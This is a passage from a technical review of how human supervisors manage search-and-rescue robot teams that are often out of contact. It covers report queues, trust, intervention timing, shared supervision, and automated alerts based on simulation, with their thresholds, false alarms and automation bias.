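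The supervisor can spread out the work by ordering the robots to return at staggered times, such as 9:50, 9:55, 10:00 and 10:05. This helps only if the robots are punctual, because a robot delayed five minutes by rubble arrives at the same time as the next one.

### Which report to read first

When several robots are waiting, reading the shortest report first gives the lowest average wait. If three reports take two, three and seven minutes to read, the robots wait an average of 2.3 minutes in that order and 5.7 minutes in the reverse order. But reading the longest report last can delay an urgent one, since it may be long because the robot has found someone.

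Lewis, Chien and colleagues, in *Task Switching and Single vs. Multiple Alarms for Supervisory Control*, tested whether people do better when software picks the next robot. In their second experiment, 30 people used eight robots to search a simulated building for 15 minutes under each of three conditions. The robots broke down in four ways, some quicker to fix than others. In one condition, people saw all the breakdowns and chose among them. In the other two, they saw one breakdown at a time, either in order of arrival or with the quickest repair first.

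| Average per session | Free choice | Order of arrival | Quickest first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdowns fixed | 17.8 | 15.7 | 17.0 |
| Victims seen by a robot's camera but not marked | 15 | 11 | 13 |
| Victims marked in error | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

The number of victims found did not differ significantly across conditions. People who chose for themselves which robot to switch to fixed the most breakdowns and were fastest to mark a victim after selecting the robot that had seen it, but they overlooked more victims and reported more frustration. Lewis and colleagues had expected the quickest-first order to perform best, since it is provably the best way to get through a queue. They suggest that people lose efficiency when they do not choose the switch themselves, and that they have to work out a new robot's situation each time.

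The only delay in this experiment was a steering lag of two to three seconds, one of the four breakdowns. Switching probably also hurts performance when robots return after an hour, and may well hurt it more. The overlooked victims are weaker evidence about such a mission, because participants had to watch live video while fixing robots, whereas pictures from a returning robot can be viewed later.

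### Rebuilding the picture after a gap

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A supervisor who has not heard from R3 for 55 minutes has to rebuild it before giving an order. Olsen and Wood divide interaction time into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling that robot's goals and problems, working out what to do, and entering the command. They found that entering the command was a minor part of that time when people controlled several robots.

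Some of this work has to be done at every return, however short the outing, and some of it grows with the amount of data. Suppose recalling R3's task takes one minute, and reading its report takes two minutes for every 20 minutes it was away. This gives the three minutes used above. For four robots the load is then:

| Time between returns | Attention per return | Supervisor busy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 80% |
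| 20 minutes | 3 minutes | 60% |
| 40 minutes | 5 minutes | 50% |

Longer outings reduce the supervisor's total work, but each report takes longer to handle, so a robot that arrives second waits up to five minutes instead of three. The reduction in work is also smaller if the supervisor forgets more during a longer gap. A supervisor who has dealt with three other robots since R3 left may need more than a minute to remember why they sent it to the warehouses. Saving the reason with the order would help.

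Stored data at least lets the supervisor set the pace. *Scaling effects for synchronous vs. asynchronous video in multi-robot search* describes an interface without live video, in which people view panoramic pictures on the map whenever they like. The rationale is that live video forces people to look at a fixed pace.

The supervisor also has to keep track of the robots that have not returned. If R1, R3 and R4 may each be on schedule, late or broken down, there are 27 combinations. That is too many to plan for, so the supervisor is likely to assume one status for each robot. If each assumption is independently right 80% of the time, all three are right only 51% of the time. A plan that relies on R3 and R4 both being where they should be is therefore less reliable than it looks. Al-Hussaini and colleagues point out that warning software faces the same problem, because it has to infer what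 robots are doing instead of observing them.

### Idle robots and hasty orders

A robot standing at the beacon is visibly idle, which puts pressure on the supervisor to send it out again quickly. Suppose the supervisor could spend two more minutes checking R3's order before sending it off. R3 earlier lost thirty minutes to searching after a missed meeting. If the check would catch a fault of that size in more than one order in 15, it is worth the delay. If three other robots are waiting behind R3, the same check takes up eight robot-minutes, and it would need to catch such a fault in more than one order in four. Some haste therefore makes sense when there is a queue, but the supervisor has to judge how much while already short of time.

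People under time pressure also send out more robots than they can manage. In *Computing the Effects of Operator Attention Allocation in Human Control* (Crandall, Cummings and colleagues, 2011), 16 people did the maze task. When they had eight robots, they sent more than six into the maze in the first minute on average. In the last minute they were pulling out robots that carried nothing, often too late, and so lost more of them. Three participants deliberately left some robots unused, a strategy that would have raised most people's scores.

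The link in this experiment had no delay, so people could still try to correct their mistake. But a supervisor who sends out one robot too many at the beacon can't call it back. Leaving R4 parked for twenty minutes may therefore be the better choice when three reports are waiting, even though it looks wasteful. Robots that pick their own tasks, as in Team CSIRO Data61's system, reduce the pressure because they don't stand idle waiting for orders.

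Other people at the base station also need the supervisor's attention. Dahiya, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *On the Impact of Interruptions During Multi-Robot Supervision Tasks*, asked 39 people to watch video from either four or nine robots and report any that stopped, circled or turned from side to side. Each person did this in three sessions, with two minutes of watching in each. One session had no interruptions. In another, people had to stop every 15 to 40 seconds to answer questions about a robot that might be faulty, and in the third they stopped as often to retype a message to a colleague.

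Interruptions did not significantly change the share of faults people reported or how quickly they reported them. People watching nine robots did much worse on both measures than people watching four. Interruptions made the work feel harder, and messages did so more than questions about robots. With nine robots, the questions did not significantly change workload.

The finding that performance held up calls for caution because the clock for a fault that began during an interruption started only when the person returned to watching. The measure therefore left out the time lost to the interruption, which a real supervisor would lose. The video was also continuous, so people could see each robot's state at a glance when they came back. A supervisor halfway through writing R3's order has more to remember, and a message from the incident commander could make them leave out a branch, though the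 study did not test this. The study does support keeping unrelated messages away from the supervisor and having someone else answer them.

### Fatigue and lives at stake

The maze sessions lasted eight minutes and the searches in Lewis and colleagues' experiments lasted 15, while a search after an earthquake can go on for days. We therefore can't learn much from either about a supervisor in the tenth hour of a shift.

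In *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (2021), 20 people controlled robots through a screen whose information was delayed by up to 2.5 seconds. Workload and frustration rose with the loss of information, and some people reported slight headaches and tired eyes. Two stopped early, at 2 and 2.5 seconds, and eleven more said that 2.5 seconds was the limit of their patience. People also waited longer between commands, as they do in remote driving. These delays are far shorter than a return event, and a supervisor who expects no news for an hour doesn't have to stare at a frozen screen. The strain in a long mission is more likely to come from bursts of reading and the waits between them.

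The people in these experiments were collecting points, whereas the supervisor in the example mission has to put aside R2's pictures of two places where someone may be lying and deal with the next robot. Milivojevic, Yusuf and colleagues (2024), in *Swift Trust in Mobile Ad Hoc Human-Robot Teams*, came a little closer to those stakes by asking volunteers to imagine that they were firefighters checking a building for gas. After a robot failed to come when called, one volunteer said, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead." But an imagined leak does not frighten people as a real one would.

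It is hard to tell from this evidence how emotional pressure affects a supervisor. They might study one picture for too long while other robots wait, or hurry every robot towards the place where someone may be alive. Lewis and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that people under extreme stress tend to leave decisions to automation. This helps if the software is right, but it also makes misplaced trust more likely.

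### Trusting a robot nobody can see

Trust in a robot means being ready to rely on it without checking. Milivojevic and colleagues divide trust into capability, predictability and integrity. When a robot is out of contact, the failure rate its supervisor assumes is one useful way to express that trust.

By the earlier calculation, a robot twenty minutes late has probably failed if robots fail on 10% of outings, but probably not if they fail on 2%. A supervisor who believes the rate is 2% when it is really 10% will keep waiting for R4 while it lies in the river. A supervisor who trusts the robots too much can therefore miss failures even while watching the clock closely.

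Too little trust wastes the robots' time. An anxious supervisor might tighten the latency bound or send another robot to recall R3, which takes the messenger away from its own search. In the example mission, cutting the bound from two hours to one would raise the ring's driving from about 17% to 50% of the team's time, if reports are still thirty minutes old on arrival.

Olsen and Wood found that people underused their robots even when they could see them. Their simulated estimates of how long a robot could work alone were consistently higher than the times they saw with people in charge. People redirected robots before the robots ran into trouble, and often gave them short, easy goals because they did not trust them to get round small obstacles. A supervisor who is as cautious when writing a set of instructions will send a robot out for, say, ten minutes' work when it could do an hour's.

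Trust in an unseen robot is also slow to correct, because each outing gives only one result. R4 would return from five outings in a row 90% of the time if it fails on 2% of outings, and 59% of the time if it fails on 10%. Five returns therefore raise the odds of the lower failure rate over the higher one by a factor of only about one and a half. The data R4 brings back can be more informative than its return alone, for example if its record shows that it nearly tipped over twice.

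The experiment by Milivojevic and colleagues is the only one here with a loss of contact that lasted minutes. They recruited 20 members of the public, a police officer and a firefighter in Bristol. Each searched an area of about 200 square metres with two wheeled robots driven by hidden staff. The volunteers scanned codes on imaginary gas pipes and had to call a robot to help with half of them. For half the volunteers, the robots did not respond to calls from the third to the sixth minute, and the tablet showed that the robot was unavailable.

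| Average per person | Full contact | Three-minute outage |
|---|---|---|
| Messages sent to the robots | 12.4 | 35.4 |
| Time taken | 6 min 15 s | 8 min 28 s |
| Codes scanned alone | 5.3 | 6.4 |

After the outage, trust was significantly lower among volunteers who had been through it. Many of the extra messages were probably repeated calls to robots that were not answering. One volunteer first assumed a signal problem but began to doubt the robot's integrity after three or four failed calls. Others thought the robots were being rude or doing something more important. Some trusted the robots again when they responded, though less than before, and most thought a proper explanation could repair trust.

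These volunteers shared a room with the robots and could watch them continue their rounds, so they had more information than a supervisor would. But the outage surprised them, whereas a supervisor who sent R3 out until 11:40 expects the silence. The result therefore applies most directly to unexpected silence, such as when a robot is overdue. A screen that shows when each robot is due would probably help, as would having robots send a reason when they come back late.

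### When to step in

Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, studied when people decide that a robot needs help. Twenty-seven people watched one simulated robot explore four tunnels, in a simulator based on Team CSIRO Data61's system from the SubT Challenge. Eleven were novices, eleven had some robotics experience, and five had a lot. In each tunnel the robot ran into difficulties and eventually got stuck or took a wrong turn. Each person could step in once per tunnel by placing waypoints for the robot to follow. Jiang and colleagues then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

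Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who gave the robot more time to recover on its own. The robot covered more ground after help from those two groups than it did alone, but there was no detectable gain after help from novices. In one tunnel the robot did better without anyone's help. This was because it had no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one, and only a few people noticed.

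Confidence was a poor indicator of skill. On a scale of one to ten, novices rated their confidence in their decisions at 7.0, the middle group at 4.2 and the most experienced group at 6.8. Only 19 people answered this question, and five experts are too few to conclude much about experts in general.

Every participant had a live view with no delay, so experienced people's skill at judging how long to let a struggling robot try came partly from watching it. A supervisor who cannot see the robots has to use that skill earlier, when writing the order, by setting how long R3 should keep trying to get past a blocked road before it gives up. It seems reasonable to expect that a novice would set this limit too short and send out rescuers too soon, but nobody in this study faced that decision.

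Most people, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help. A robot that is out of contact can ask only by driving back into range, which takes R2 half an hour, so the order also has to specify which problems are worth the trip.

### Sharing the robots between supervisors

A second supervisor shortens the queue. If two people divide the four robots between them, each is busy 30% of the time, and a returning robot finds its supervisor busy 15% of the time instead of 45%. If either person can take any robot, a robot waits only when both are busy, which happens about 6% of the time. Gao, Cummings and Solovey call these arrangements sector and pooled teams, and compared them using 24 simulated rescue robots.

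Sharing a pool of robots between two operators requires both to know what every robot is doing, though it seems better in theory. *Direct and Indirect Communication in Multi-Human Multi-Robot Interaction* (Patel, Ramaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which people did better when each had their own robots. When they shared a pool, they risked giving the same robot conflicting goals.

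Patel and colleagues had 18 people work in pairs to move objects with nine real robots. They compared four conditions: no communication, talk and gestures, a shared screen that showed each person's actions to the other, and talk and gestures combined with the screen. In the combined condition, people gave their highest ratings to the information they had and to the robots' predictability and reliability. Workload ratings did not differ significantly between conditions. The people and robots were in the same room, and there was no delay.

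When two people supervise robots together, their links may not be equally good. In the main experiment of *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction*, ten pairs worked with good information for both, poor information for both, or good information for only one. When the links differed, the person with the poorer one found the work harder and trusted the robots less than their partner did. Ten of the 20 participants said they would want the good link for themselves, and five said they would rather give it to their partner. One liked the slow link because it left more time to think.

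Adding supervisors also stops helping at some point. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo identify two limits, task saturation and task diffusion. Olsen and Wood use "task saturation" for a task that does not justify as many robots as people could control. Whetten and colleagues also found that teams whose members specialised tended to do better, and their simulations suggest that supervisors may be more effective when working below full capacity. This agrees with the queueing figures, in which a supervisor who is busy 90% of the time has no slack when two robots need attention at once.

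Pooling has a further problem when robots are out of contact, because both supervisors have to work from the same information. In a simulation that Tian and colleagues ran with two teams, each supervisor's information about their own robots was never more than 85 seconds old, but information passing between the teams was up to 284 seconds old. The simulation tested software, not people, but a supervisor who redirects the other team's robot using information that old could easily contradict an order the other supervisor has just given. Dividing the robots between the supervisors avoids this, and they can still share the work of reading the queue. When two of one supervisor's robots return together, the other can look through the second set of pictures and leave the orders to the supervisor who sent the robot out.

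## Automated warnings and task suggestions

Two supervisors reading reports together can still miss that R3 is about to wait for a robot that will not arrive. Software can check for such problems every time a robot returns and issue an alert, a warning that a current or planned course is likely to go wrong. Many alert systems for robot teams only report what has already happened, which is little help when R3 is out of contact until 11:40. Al-Hussaini and colleagues wanted to predict trouble early enough for the supervisor to change an order or send a messenger.

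### From a report to an alert

The software needs four inputs: each robot's instructions, its latest known state and position, estimates of how often things like breakdowns happen, and the supervisor's list of events to watch for. The list also gives the probability at which each event should trigger an alert.

In the example mission, R2's return at 10:00 triggers a new check. The software treats each instruction set as a state machine and starts each one from the latest update about that robot. R2 is at the beacon at 10:00, R1 was on its side at 9:40, and R3 and R4 left the beacon at 9:05. The simulation begins at 9:05, the earliest of these times, and moves each robot forward from its latest update. It therefore estimates what the supervisor missed between 9:05 and 10:00 before it predicts what will happen next.

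The simulation includes all four robots together because their orders depend on one another. Whether a robot breaks down, how long a search takes and whether a rescue succeeds are all random. Each run produces one possible course of the mission and ends when every robot has returned or broken down. The simulation models driving, searching and waiting but not wheels or obstacles, so a computer can complete many runs quickly.

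Suppose R4's order includes rescuing any broken-down robot it finds. In 20 runs out of 1,000, R4 comes across R1 in time and sets it upright, and R1 still gets to the fuel station before 10:40. The other 980 runs end without a meeting, so the estimated probability of a missed meeting is 98%. If the supervisor has asked for an alert at 30%, the supervisor receives one.

A supervisor with nothing else to do could work this out from R2's report. But R2 has also brought two pictures of places where someone may be lying, and a supervisor checking them could easily forget that two other robots had planned to meet.

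### Six kinds of event

Al-Hussaini and colleagues list six kinds of event that supervisors may want alerts for. The examples here come from the example mission, with some invented details.

| Event | Example |
|---|---|
| A robot switches back and forth between two tasks | R3 keeps leaving its search to try the same failed rescue |
| A rendezvous is unlikely to happen | R1 tips over before its meeting with R3 |
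| A rescue is unlikely to happen, or happens too often | R4 has moved on to an area from which its order never sends it back to R1 |
| A robot is likely to drive through a risky area | R4 is due to cross a bridge that R2 has just seen cracking |
| Too many robots search one area | Three robots are in the school at once |
| A robot drives too long to or from a meeting or rescue | R3 drives for 40 minutes to swap data for two |

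The supervisor can choose from this list or add to it. The software needs each event as a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about when things happen and in what order. The formula for R3's missed meeting is:

P≥0.3 [ □(10:30, 10:40) ¬(R1 at fuel station ∧ R3 at fuel station) ]

The square means "at every moment in this interval", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". In words, the alert appears if, in at least 30% of the simulated runs, R1 and R3 are never at the fuel station at the same time between 10:30 and 10:40. The part in square brackets is either true or false in each run, and the estimated probability is the share of runs in which it is true.

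The published formula has a diamond, meaning "at some moment", in place of the square, so it is true if the two robots are apart at any point in the interval. If R3 arrived at 10:30 and R1 at 10:32, the software would count a successful meeting as a missed one. The description beside the formula reads "never being together", so this looks like a mistake. If specialists can make it at a desk, a supervisor should not have to write formulas during a mission. Ready-made formulas with blanks for the robots, place and times seem much safer.

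### Knock-on effects and rare faults

Simulation is most useful where one robot's trouble affects another indirectly. In one test, a single robot's breakdown cut a second robot's chance of making its rendezvous by 0 to 41%, depending on where and when the breakdown happened. The second robot had orders to help any broken-down robot nearby before going to the rendezvous, so a breakdown close to its route at the wrong time could force a detour and make it late.

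The effect of a rescue on R3's meeting depends on when the rescue starts. Suppose R3's order also tells it to rescue any broken-down robot it comes across, and an attempt takes 15 minutes. R3 leaves the warehouses at 10:20 for the ten-minute drive to the fuel station, and the meeting window closes at 10:40. A rescue that starts at 9:40 leaves R3 less time to search but does not affect the meeting. One that starts between 10:15 and 10:30 makes R3 miss it. After the meeting, a rescue no longer affects R1. A supervisor would have to repeat this calculation for every robot and every possible breakdown.

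Some faults are too rare for ordinary simulation to find easily. Al-Hussaini and colleagues showed this with a carelessly written rescue order that makes a robot keep repeating the same failed attempt. The loop occurred in three of 20,000 ordinary runs, an estimated probability of 0.00015. With so few cases the estimate is rough, and the true probability could easily be a fifth of that or nearly three times as high. At the estimated rate, 500 ordinary runs would have only a 7% chance of showing the fault.

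Their answer is to force the events that lead to the fault, here a breakdown near the robot and a failed rescue, and then correct for how unlikely those events are:

P(fault) = P(trigger) × P(fault, given trigger)

As an invented example, suppose the trigger has a probability of 0.0002 and the robot goes into the loop in 325 of 500 runs where the trigger is forced, or 65%. The probability of the loop is then 0.0002 × 0.65 = 0.00013. Al-Hussaini and colleagues got the same figure from 500 runs, close to the 0.00015 from 20,000 runs. They put the saving at a factor of at least 100, but their numbers support a factor of about 28, since they say that ordinary simulation would need at least 14,000 runs.

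The method works only if a person or software has identified the right triggers. If something else could also start the loop, such as a faulty sensor reporting a broken-down robot where there is none, the forced runs would miss it.

A fault that occurs once in 6,700 missions can be worth fixing, because the fix takes only a few words while R3 is still at the beacon and each attempt puts the rescuer at risk, though a supervisor might reasonably ignore a fault that rare. The probability also changes as reports arrive. If R2 reports a broken-down robot on R3's route, part of the trigger has already happened and the fault is much more likely, which is a good reason to run the check again after every return.

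### Proving that something cannot happen

If an event never occurs in 500 ordinary runs, its probability is likely below 0.6% but may not be zero. For some events, the software can do better without using probabilities.

The method draws each robot's states as points and joins them with arrows wherever the robot can move from one to the next, ignoring the conditions on the arrows. It then follows every arrow from the robot's last known state to find all the states the robot can reach, which takes only a moment. In R3's order, the only arrows from the second warehouse search lead to the return and then to waiting at the beacon. If R3 was last known to be in its second search, it will therefore not wait for R1 at the fuel station again, however the mission goes.

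Other robots can invalidate the proof by relaying new orders to R3 or reviving a broken-down robot, so the proof also requires that no working robot has either task among its reachable states. An order with a blank argument, such as "rescue any broken-down robot", does not name R1 but could well apply to it, so Al-Hussaini and colleagues mark blank arguments separately from named ones.

The software can also rule out events by time. It divides the straight-line distance by the robot's top speed, which gives the earliest possible arrival. Applied to R1, this shows how a single open-ended order can spoil a proof. If no robot in the field has a rescue or relay task, R1 will certainly miss the 10:30 meeting, because it is on its side and nobody will come. If R4 has an order to rescue any robot it finds, the software has to work out the best case:

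1. R4 left the beacon at 9:05 and R1 lies at most 600 metres away, so R4 could have been there by 9:25.
2. R1 was still on its side at 9:40, so no successful rescue can have happened before then.
3. R1 is at most 1,500 metres from the fuel station, a drive of 50 minutes, so it could arrive by 10:30.

The meeting window is open until 10:40, so the software cannot rule out the meeting, although it is very unlikely according to the simulations. The calculation favors "possible" at every step, even treating the rescue itself as taking no time, so a result of "cannot" is trustworthy.

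The guarantee depends on R2's report about R1 being right, the robots following their instruction sets without software errors, and nobody else interfering. If a passer-by set R1 upright, for example, the proof would no longer apply. Because the method ignores the conditions on the arrows, it can show that a robot will never reach a state, but not that it will.

### Suggesting what to do instead

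When an alert warns that R3 will wait in vain, the supervisor still has to find a better plan. The group has since worked on this problem. Al-Hussaini, Gregory and colleagues (2020) applied alerts to the choice of tasks in *Generating Alerts to Assist With Task Assignments in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Teams*. *Generating Task Reallocation Suggestions to Handle Contingencies in Human-Supervised Multi-Robot Missions* (2023), from the University of Southern California, is about reassigning tasks when something goes wrong. In *Assessing the Impact of Alerts on the Human Supervisor's Decision-Making Performance*, Al-Hussaini, Guan and colleagues (2024) use rules of thumb to pick out some promising tasks and forward simulation to estimate how each would turn out.

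The first step matters because there are so many possible plans. If each of four robots could do any of seven tasks in any of ten places, each would have 70 options and the team would have about 24 million possible plans. Simulating each plan 500 times would take about 12 billion runs. If rules of thumb, such as "send the nearest free robot", cut the list to ten plans, 5,000 runs are enough, but the best plan may not be among the ten.

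Software can also act on its own suggestion when its confidence is high enough. *Cognitive Guardrails for Open-World Decision Making in Autonomous Drone Swarms* (2025) describes a simulated search by seven drones for a child lost in the Rocky Mountains. The software keeps a degree of belief in each of several search strategies and starts by searching a region. New evidence then makes searching the waterways look much better, but not by enough for the software to switch automatically, so it alerts the supervisor. Once the supervisor confirms the change, one drone goes to the lakeshore and three sweep the lake. The software therefore has two thresholds, a lower one for requesting confirmation and a higher one for acting without it. Requesting confirmation works only if the supervisor can answer and the drones can receive the answer.

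### Copilot

Team CoSTAR, led from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, used an assistant called Copilot in the SubT final. Copilot focused mainly on getting robots ready and into the course, while they were still in contact. According to *Copiloting Autonomous Multi-Robot Missions* (Kaufmann, Trybula and colleagues, 2022), a pit crew member used to read out paper checklists and tell the supervisor what to do next. DARPA then cut the staging-area staff from ten people to five. Since lifting a robot takes at least two people, the team wanted software to run the checklists.

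Copilot holds a list of tasks for each robot, such as switching on sensors or starting software. Each task has a duration, an earliest start, a latest finish and a list of tasks that must come first. Getting four robots into the course takes about 60 tasks. A planning program works out a new schedule about every 1.5 seconds, and also whenever a task runs late or the supervisor changes the plan. If no schedule fits, the program loosens some deadlines, for instance by letting preparations run a few minutes into the mission, and notifies the supervisor in critical cases.

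Before and after each task, Copilot checks that the right conditions hold. If a task fails, it tries again several times and then reports the failure. Most routine steps need no human input, but a robot does not enter the course until the supervisor gives a "go". An early version left most steps to the supervisor, who also had to confirm each one. It saved people from remembering tasks but gave them more buttons to press.

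At the 2020 urban event, without Copilot, the team took more than five and a half minutes on average to send in each robot. In the first preliminary run of the final, with Copilot, it sent in six robots in 5 minutes and 31 seconds. At the 2020 pace, that would have taken 33 minutes, more than half of an hour-long run. In the other two runs of the final, the first three robots each took less than a minute. The team had also redesigned its whole interface between the two events, so Copilot cannot account for all of the speedup, though the smaller crew should have slowed the team down.

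Copilot shows that a supervisor will accept software that plans and reschedules dozens of small tasks if the software leaves the irreversible step to a person. Sending R3 out of range is such a step in the example mission, and an instruction set could go through the same kind of check before the supervisor gives the "go". Copilot doesn't predict what a robot will do once it is out of contact.

### What people do with alerts

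The tests above used simulated robots or took place in competitions. To find out whether alerts help supervisors, researchers have to compare people who get them with people who don't.

Early evidence was mixed. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) had people search for victims with a robot team while seeing no alarms, all alarms at once, or only the most important alarm. The alarms flagged faults in individual robots, not victims. People who saw all the alarms were quicker to notice both robot faults and victims who came into a camera's view, but the three groups searched the same amount of ground and found about as many victims. Noticing things a little sooner may not matter much if a session leaves time to catch up. Noticing them late could matter far more when reports arrive an hour apart.

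In *Show Me What's Wrong*, Bahodi, van Berkel and colleagues (2024) tested 22 novices, most of them students. Each watched either three or six simulated robots follow planned routes, with and without alerts, for two and a half minutes at a time. Every five seconds a robot began to drift off its route. Unless the person steered it back within six seconds, it either corrected itself or stopped. A robot earned 10 points a second on its route, 5 while drifting and none when stopped. The researchers excluded one person who preferred to watch without intervening.

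With six robots, alerts cut the median number of stopped robots from two to zero, and people corrected a drifting robot about two seconds sooner. With three robots, they corrected it about one second sooner. Alerts added only about 170 points to the score on average, or 2% of the 9,000 that six robots would have earned if they had never left their routes. The robots mostly kept earning some points even when nobody was attending to them.

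The interviews were more worrying, because more than half of the participants said that when alerts were on, they watched the alert list and used the map mainly to steer robots back. Some found this easier but lost track of the other robots. One said, "it was much easier to just watch for the warning signs". Six people kept relying on the map. Every alert in this experiment correctly identified a drifting robot, so the participants had little reason to doubt the list.

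The 2024 experiment by Al-Hussaini and colleagues is closest to the example mission because it tested the group's own alerts and suggestions in missions with intermittent communication. With little training, supervisors who had alerts made better and faster decisions, and their missions went better. People who trusted automation more did better with alerts, and those who were agreeable and conscientious gained the most. The abstract gives no participant numbers or effect sizes, so it is unclear from it whether decisions were seconds or minutes faster. The personality findings in particular need independent replication, because a study that compares several traits can easily find an effect or two by chance.

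Newer work has looked at which alerts are worth raising. In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) had 20 people, mainly novices, supervise one real walking robot outdoors for three ten-minute sessions. Participants also had to check pictures of objects the robot had detected. One session had no alerts. In another, fixed rules raised an alert when the robot had moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. In the third, a learned program decided when to raise an alert.

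The program had trained on 134 simulated runs with human help, from the group's earlier study of novices and experts. It learned to estimate how much progress the robot would make alone and how much a person's help would add. It mostly requested help when its estimate of solo progress was low, and more often when its estimate of the benefit from help was high.

| Average per session | No alerts | Fixed rules | Learned |
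|---|---|---|---|
| Ground explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score (out of 100) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The robot explored significantly more ground with the learned alerts than in either of the other sessions, and people found the work easier. Trust and ratings of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly. Multiplying the averages gives roughly seven useful alerts per session with the learned program and eight with the fixed rules. The advantage therefore seems to come more from better timing and fewer pointless interruptions than from catching more problems.

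This robot was in contact the whole time, so an alert required only a glance from the operator. The same two estimates could still help a robot that is out of contact decide whether to drive back and ask for help, but the program would need training on requests that take much more time.

### When the estimates are wrong

All the simulated probabilities depend on estimates of how often robots fail and how long tasks take. Al-Hussaini and colleagues acknowledge that such models are hard to build and that the results may represent reality poorly as missions get larger and more uncertain.

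Suppose the model assumes that R2 and R4 each have a 2% chance of failing on the way to a rendezvous. The estimated chance that the meeting fails is then 4%. If the ground is worse than expected and the real figure is 10% each, the meeting fails 19% of the time. A supervisor who has asked for alerts at 10% gets none, because the estimate is still 4%. More simulations do not help, since even 20,000 runs with the wrong failure rate only make the 4% estimate more precise. Forced runs have the same weakness, because their results are multiplied by the assumed probability of the trigger.

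If the simulation treats breakdowns as independent, it will underestimate how often a single aftershock wrecks two plans at once, which is when the supervisor most needs a warning.

The software can rely on reachability wherever possible, because it uses only the orders, the last reports and the top speeds. It can also run the simulation several times with different failure rates. If the alert about R1 appears whether robots fail on 2% or 10% of outings, the supervisor can act on it. If it appears only at 10%, the supervisor knows that it depends on the assumed failure rate. The software could also raise that rate as reports of breakdowns arrive.

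### False alarms and thresholds

Even a perfect model raises some alerts for events that don't happen. If the alert threshold is 30%, an event with exactly that probability fails to happen seven times out of ten. Bahodi and colleagues review research showing that false alarms reduce people's trust in a system and that, in driving, early alarms reduced confidence more than late ones. This is a problem for robots out of contact, because alerts about them have to come early. A messenger needs half an hour to reach R3, for example. If the supervisor acts on an alert and the predicted problem doesn't happen, nobody finds out whether the alert was right.

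Alerts also take time to read. Suppose the software checks 40 possible events each time a robot returns, and two of them are real problems. If it catches 90% of real problems and wrongly flags 10% of the rest, it raises an average of 1.8 correct alerts and 3.8 false ones. At half a minute each, the alerts add almost three minutes to the three the supervisor already needs for each robot. With four robots returning every 20 minutes, the supervisor would have about 23 minutes of work every 20 minutes. Cutting the false alarm rate to 2% would reduce this to about 17 minutes.

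Another approach is to make each check quicker. Kaufmann and colleagues report that reviewing one possible find took about 90 seconds in Team CoSTAR's old interface. The new interface put the picture, map and controls together, with a target of 15 seconds per review. The team could then lower the confidence threshold at which its software flagged an object, and the supervisor reviewed nearly six times as many possible finds in the same total time. The team missed fewer objects but got more false alarms, which the supervisor now had time to check.

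In 2019 Al-Hussaini and colleagues left the choice of thresholds to future work. They planned to learn supervisors' preferences from experiments in which people choose between mission outcomes. Simple arithmetic shows why a single threshold will not do. Acting on an alert pays if the probability of the event is higher than

cost of acting ÷ (loss if it happens × chance that acting prevents it)

This table gives costs and losses in minutes of one robot's time. For robots in the field, it uses the earlier estimate that a messenger gets through 72% of the time.

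| Situation | Loss | Cost of acting | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting will fail, order still on the supervisor's screen | 30 | 1 | 3% |
| Meeting will fail, robot already in the field | 30 | 20 | 93% |
| Robot will be destroyed with five hours left, already in the field | 300 | 60 | 28% |

A 30% alert threshold would be much too high for the order on the screen, much too low for the same fault in the field, and about right for the robot at risk of being lost. It therefore makes sense to set low thresholds while a robot is at the beacon and raise them for small problems once it has left.

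The calculation doesn't account for lives. If R3 is carrying a recording of someone tapping, thirty minutes of robot time understates the loss from a missed meeting. The supervisor or the incident commander has to choose another value, preferably before the mission, because experiments with students can't determine it.

Learned alerts don't require anyone to set a threshold by hand. The program of Jiang and colleagues picks whichever option it predicts will bring more progress, but someone still has to define progress. They measured it by the area explored, which gives the program no basis for requesting help with a possible survivor.

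### Leaning on the alerts

A supervisor who gets used to good alerts may stop looking for problems without them. Researchers distinguish complacency, which is watching a system too little because it usually works, from automation bias, which is following its advice when the advice is wrong. Task suggestions add the risk of automation bias to that of complacency. In their master's thesis, *Explainable Alerts for Drone Swarm-based Search and Rescue*, Andersen and Michaelsen (2023) report that too much trust in the software can erode people's own expertise, and that this is hard to prevent.

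The harm depends on how good the software is. Suppose a supervisor without alerts catches 60% of the faults in a plan. The table gives the share caught by the software, the supervisor or both, assuming they miss faults independently.

| Supervisor with alerts | Software catches 80% | Software catches 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Checks as carefully as before | 92% | 76% |
| Catches half as many as before | 86% | 58% |
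| Stops checking | 80% | 40% |

With good software, even a supervisor who has stopped checking does better than one working without alerts. With poor software, a supervisor who relaxes does slightly worse than one without alerts, and one who stops checking does much worse. The supervisor can't easily tell whether the software is good, because a missed fault raises no alert. Software that works well in training may also perform poorly in a real disaster, when the failure rates it uses no longer match conditions.

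The 2024 finding that people who were trusting did better with alerts fits the left-hand column. If the alerts had often been wrong, that trust would probably have made their performance worse, though no such test appears in the abstract.

Bahodi and colleagues recommend that designers encourage people to keep an overview, and point out that pilots train to scan their instruments and the horizon in a regular pattern. Several of their participants wanted the alerts on the map itself, where they would also see the other robots. For a supervisor whose robots are out of contact, the map could also show how old the latest information about each robot is.

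Writing R3's order before seeing the alerts may also help the supervisor, because the software then checks their judgement instead of replacing it. This takes longer than accepting a suggestion, and the supervisor may not have time when three robots are waiting at the beacon. The screen should also list what the software checked, so that if no alert appears for R4, the supervisor knows whether the software found the bridge safe or had no information about it.

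## What competitions, field trials and real disasters show

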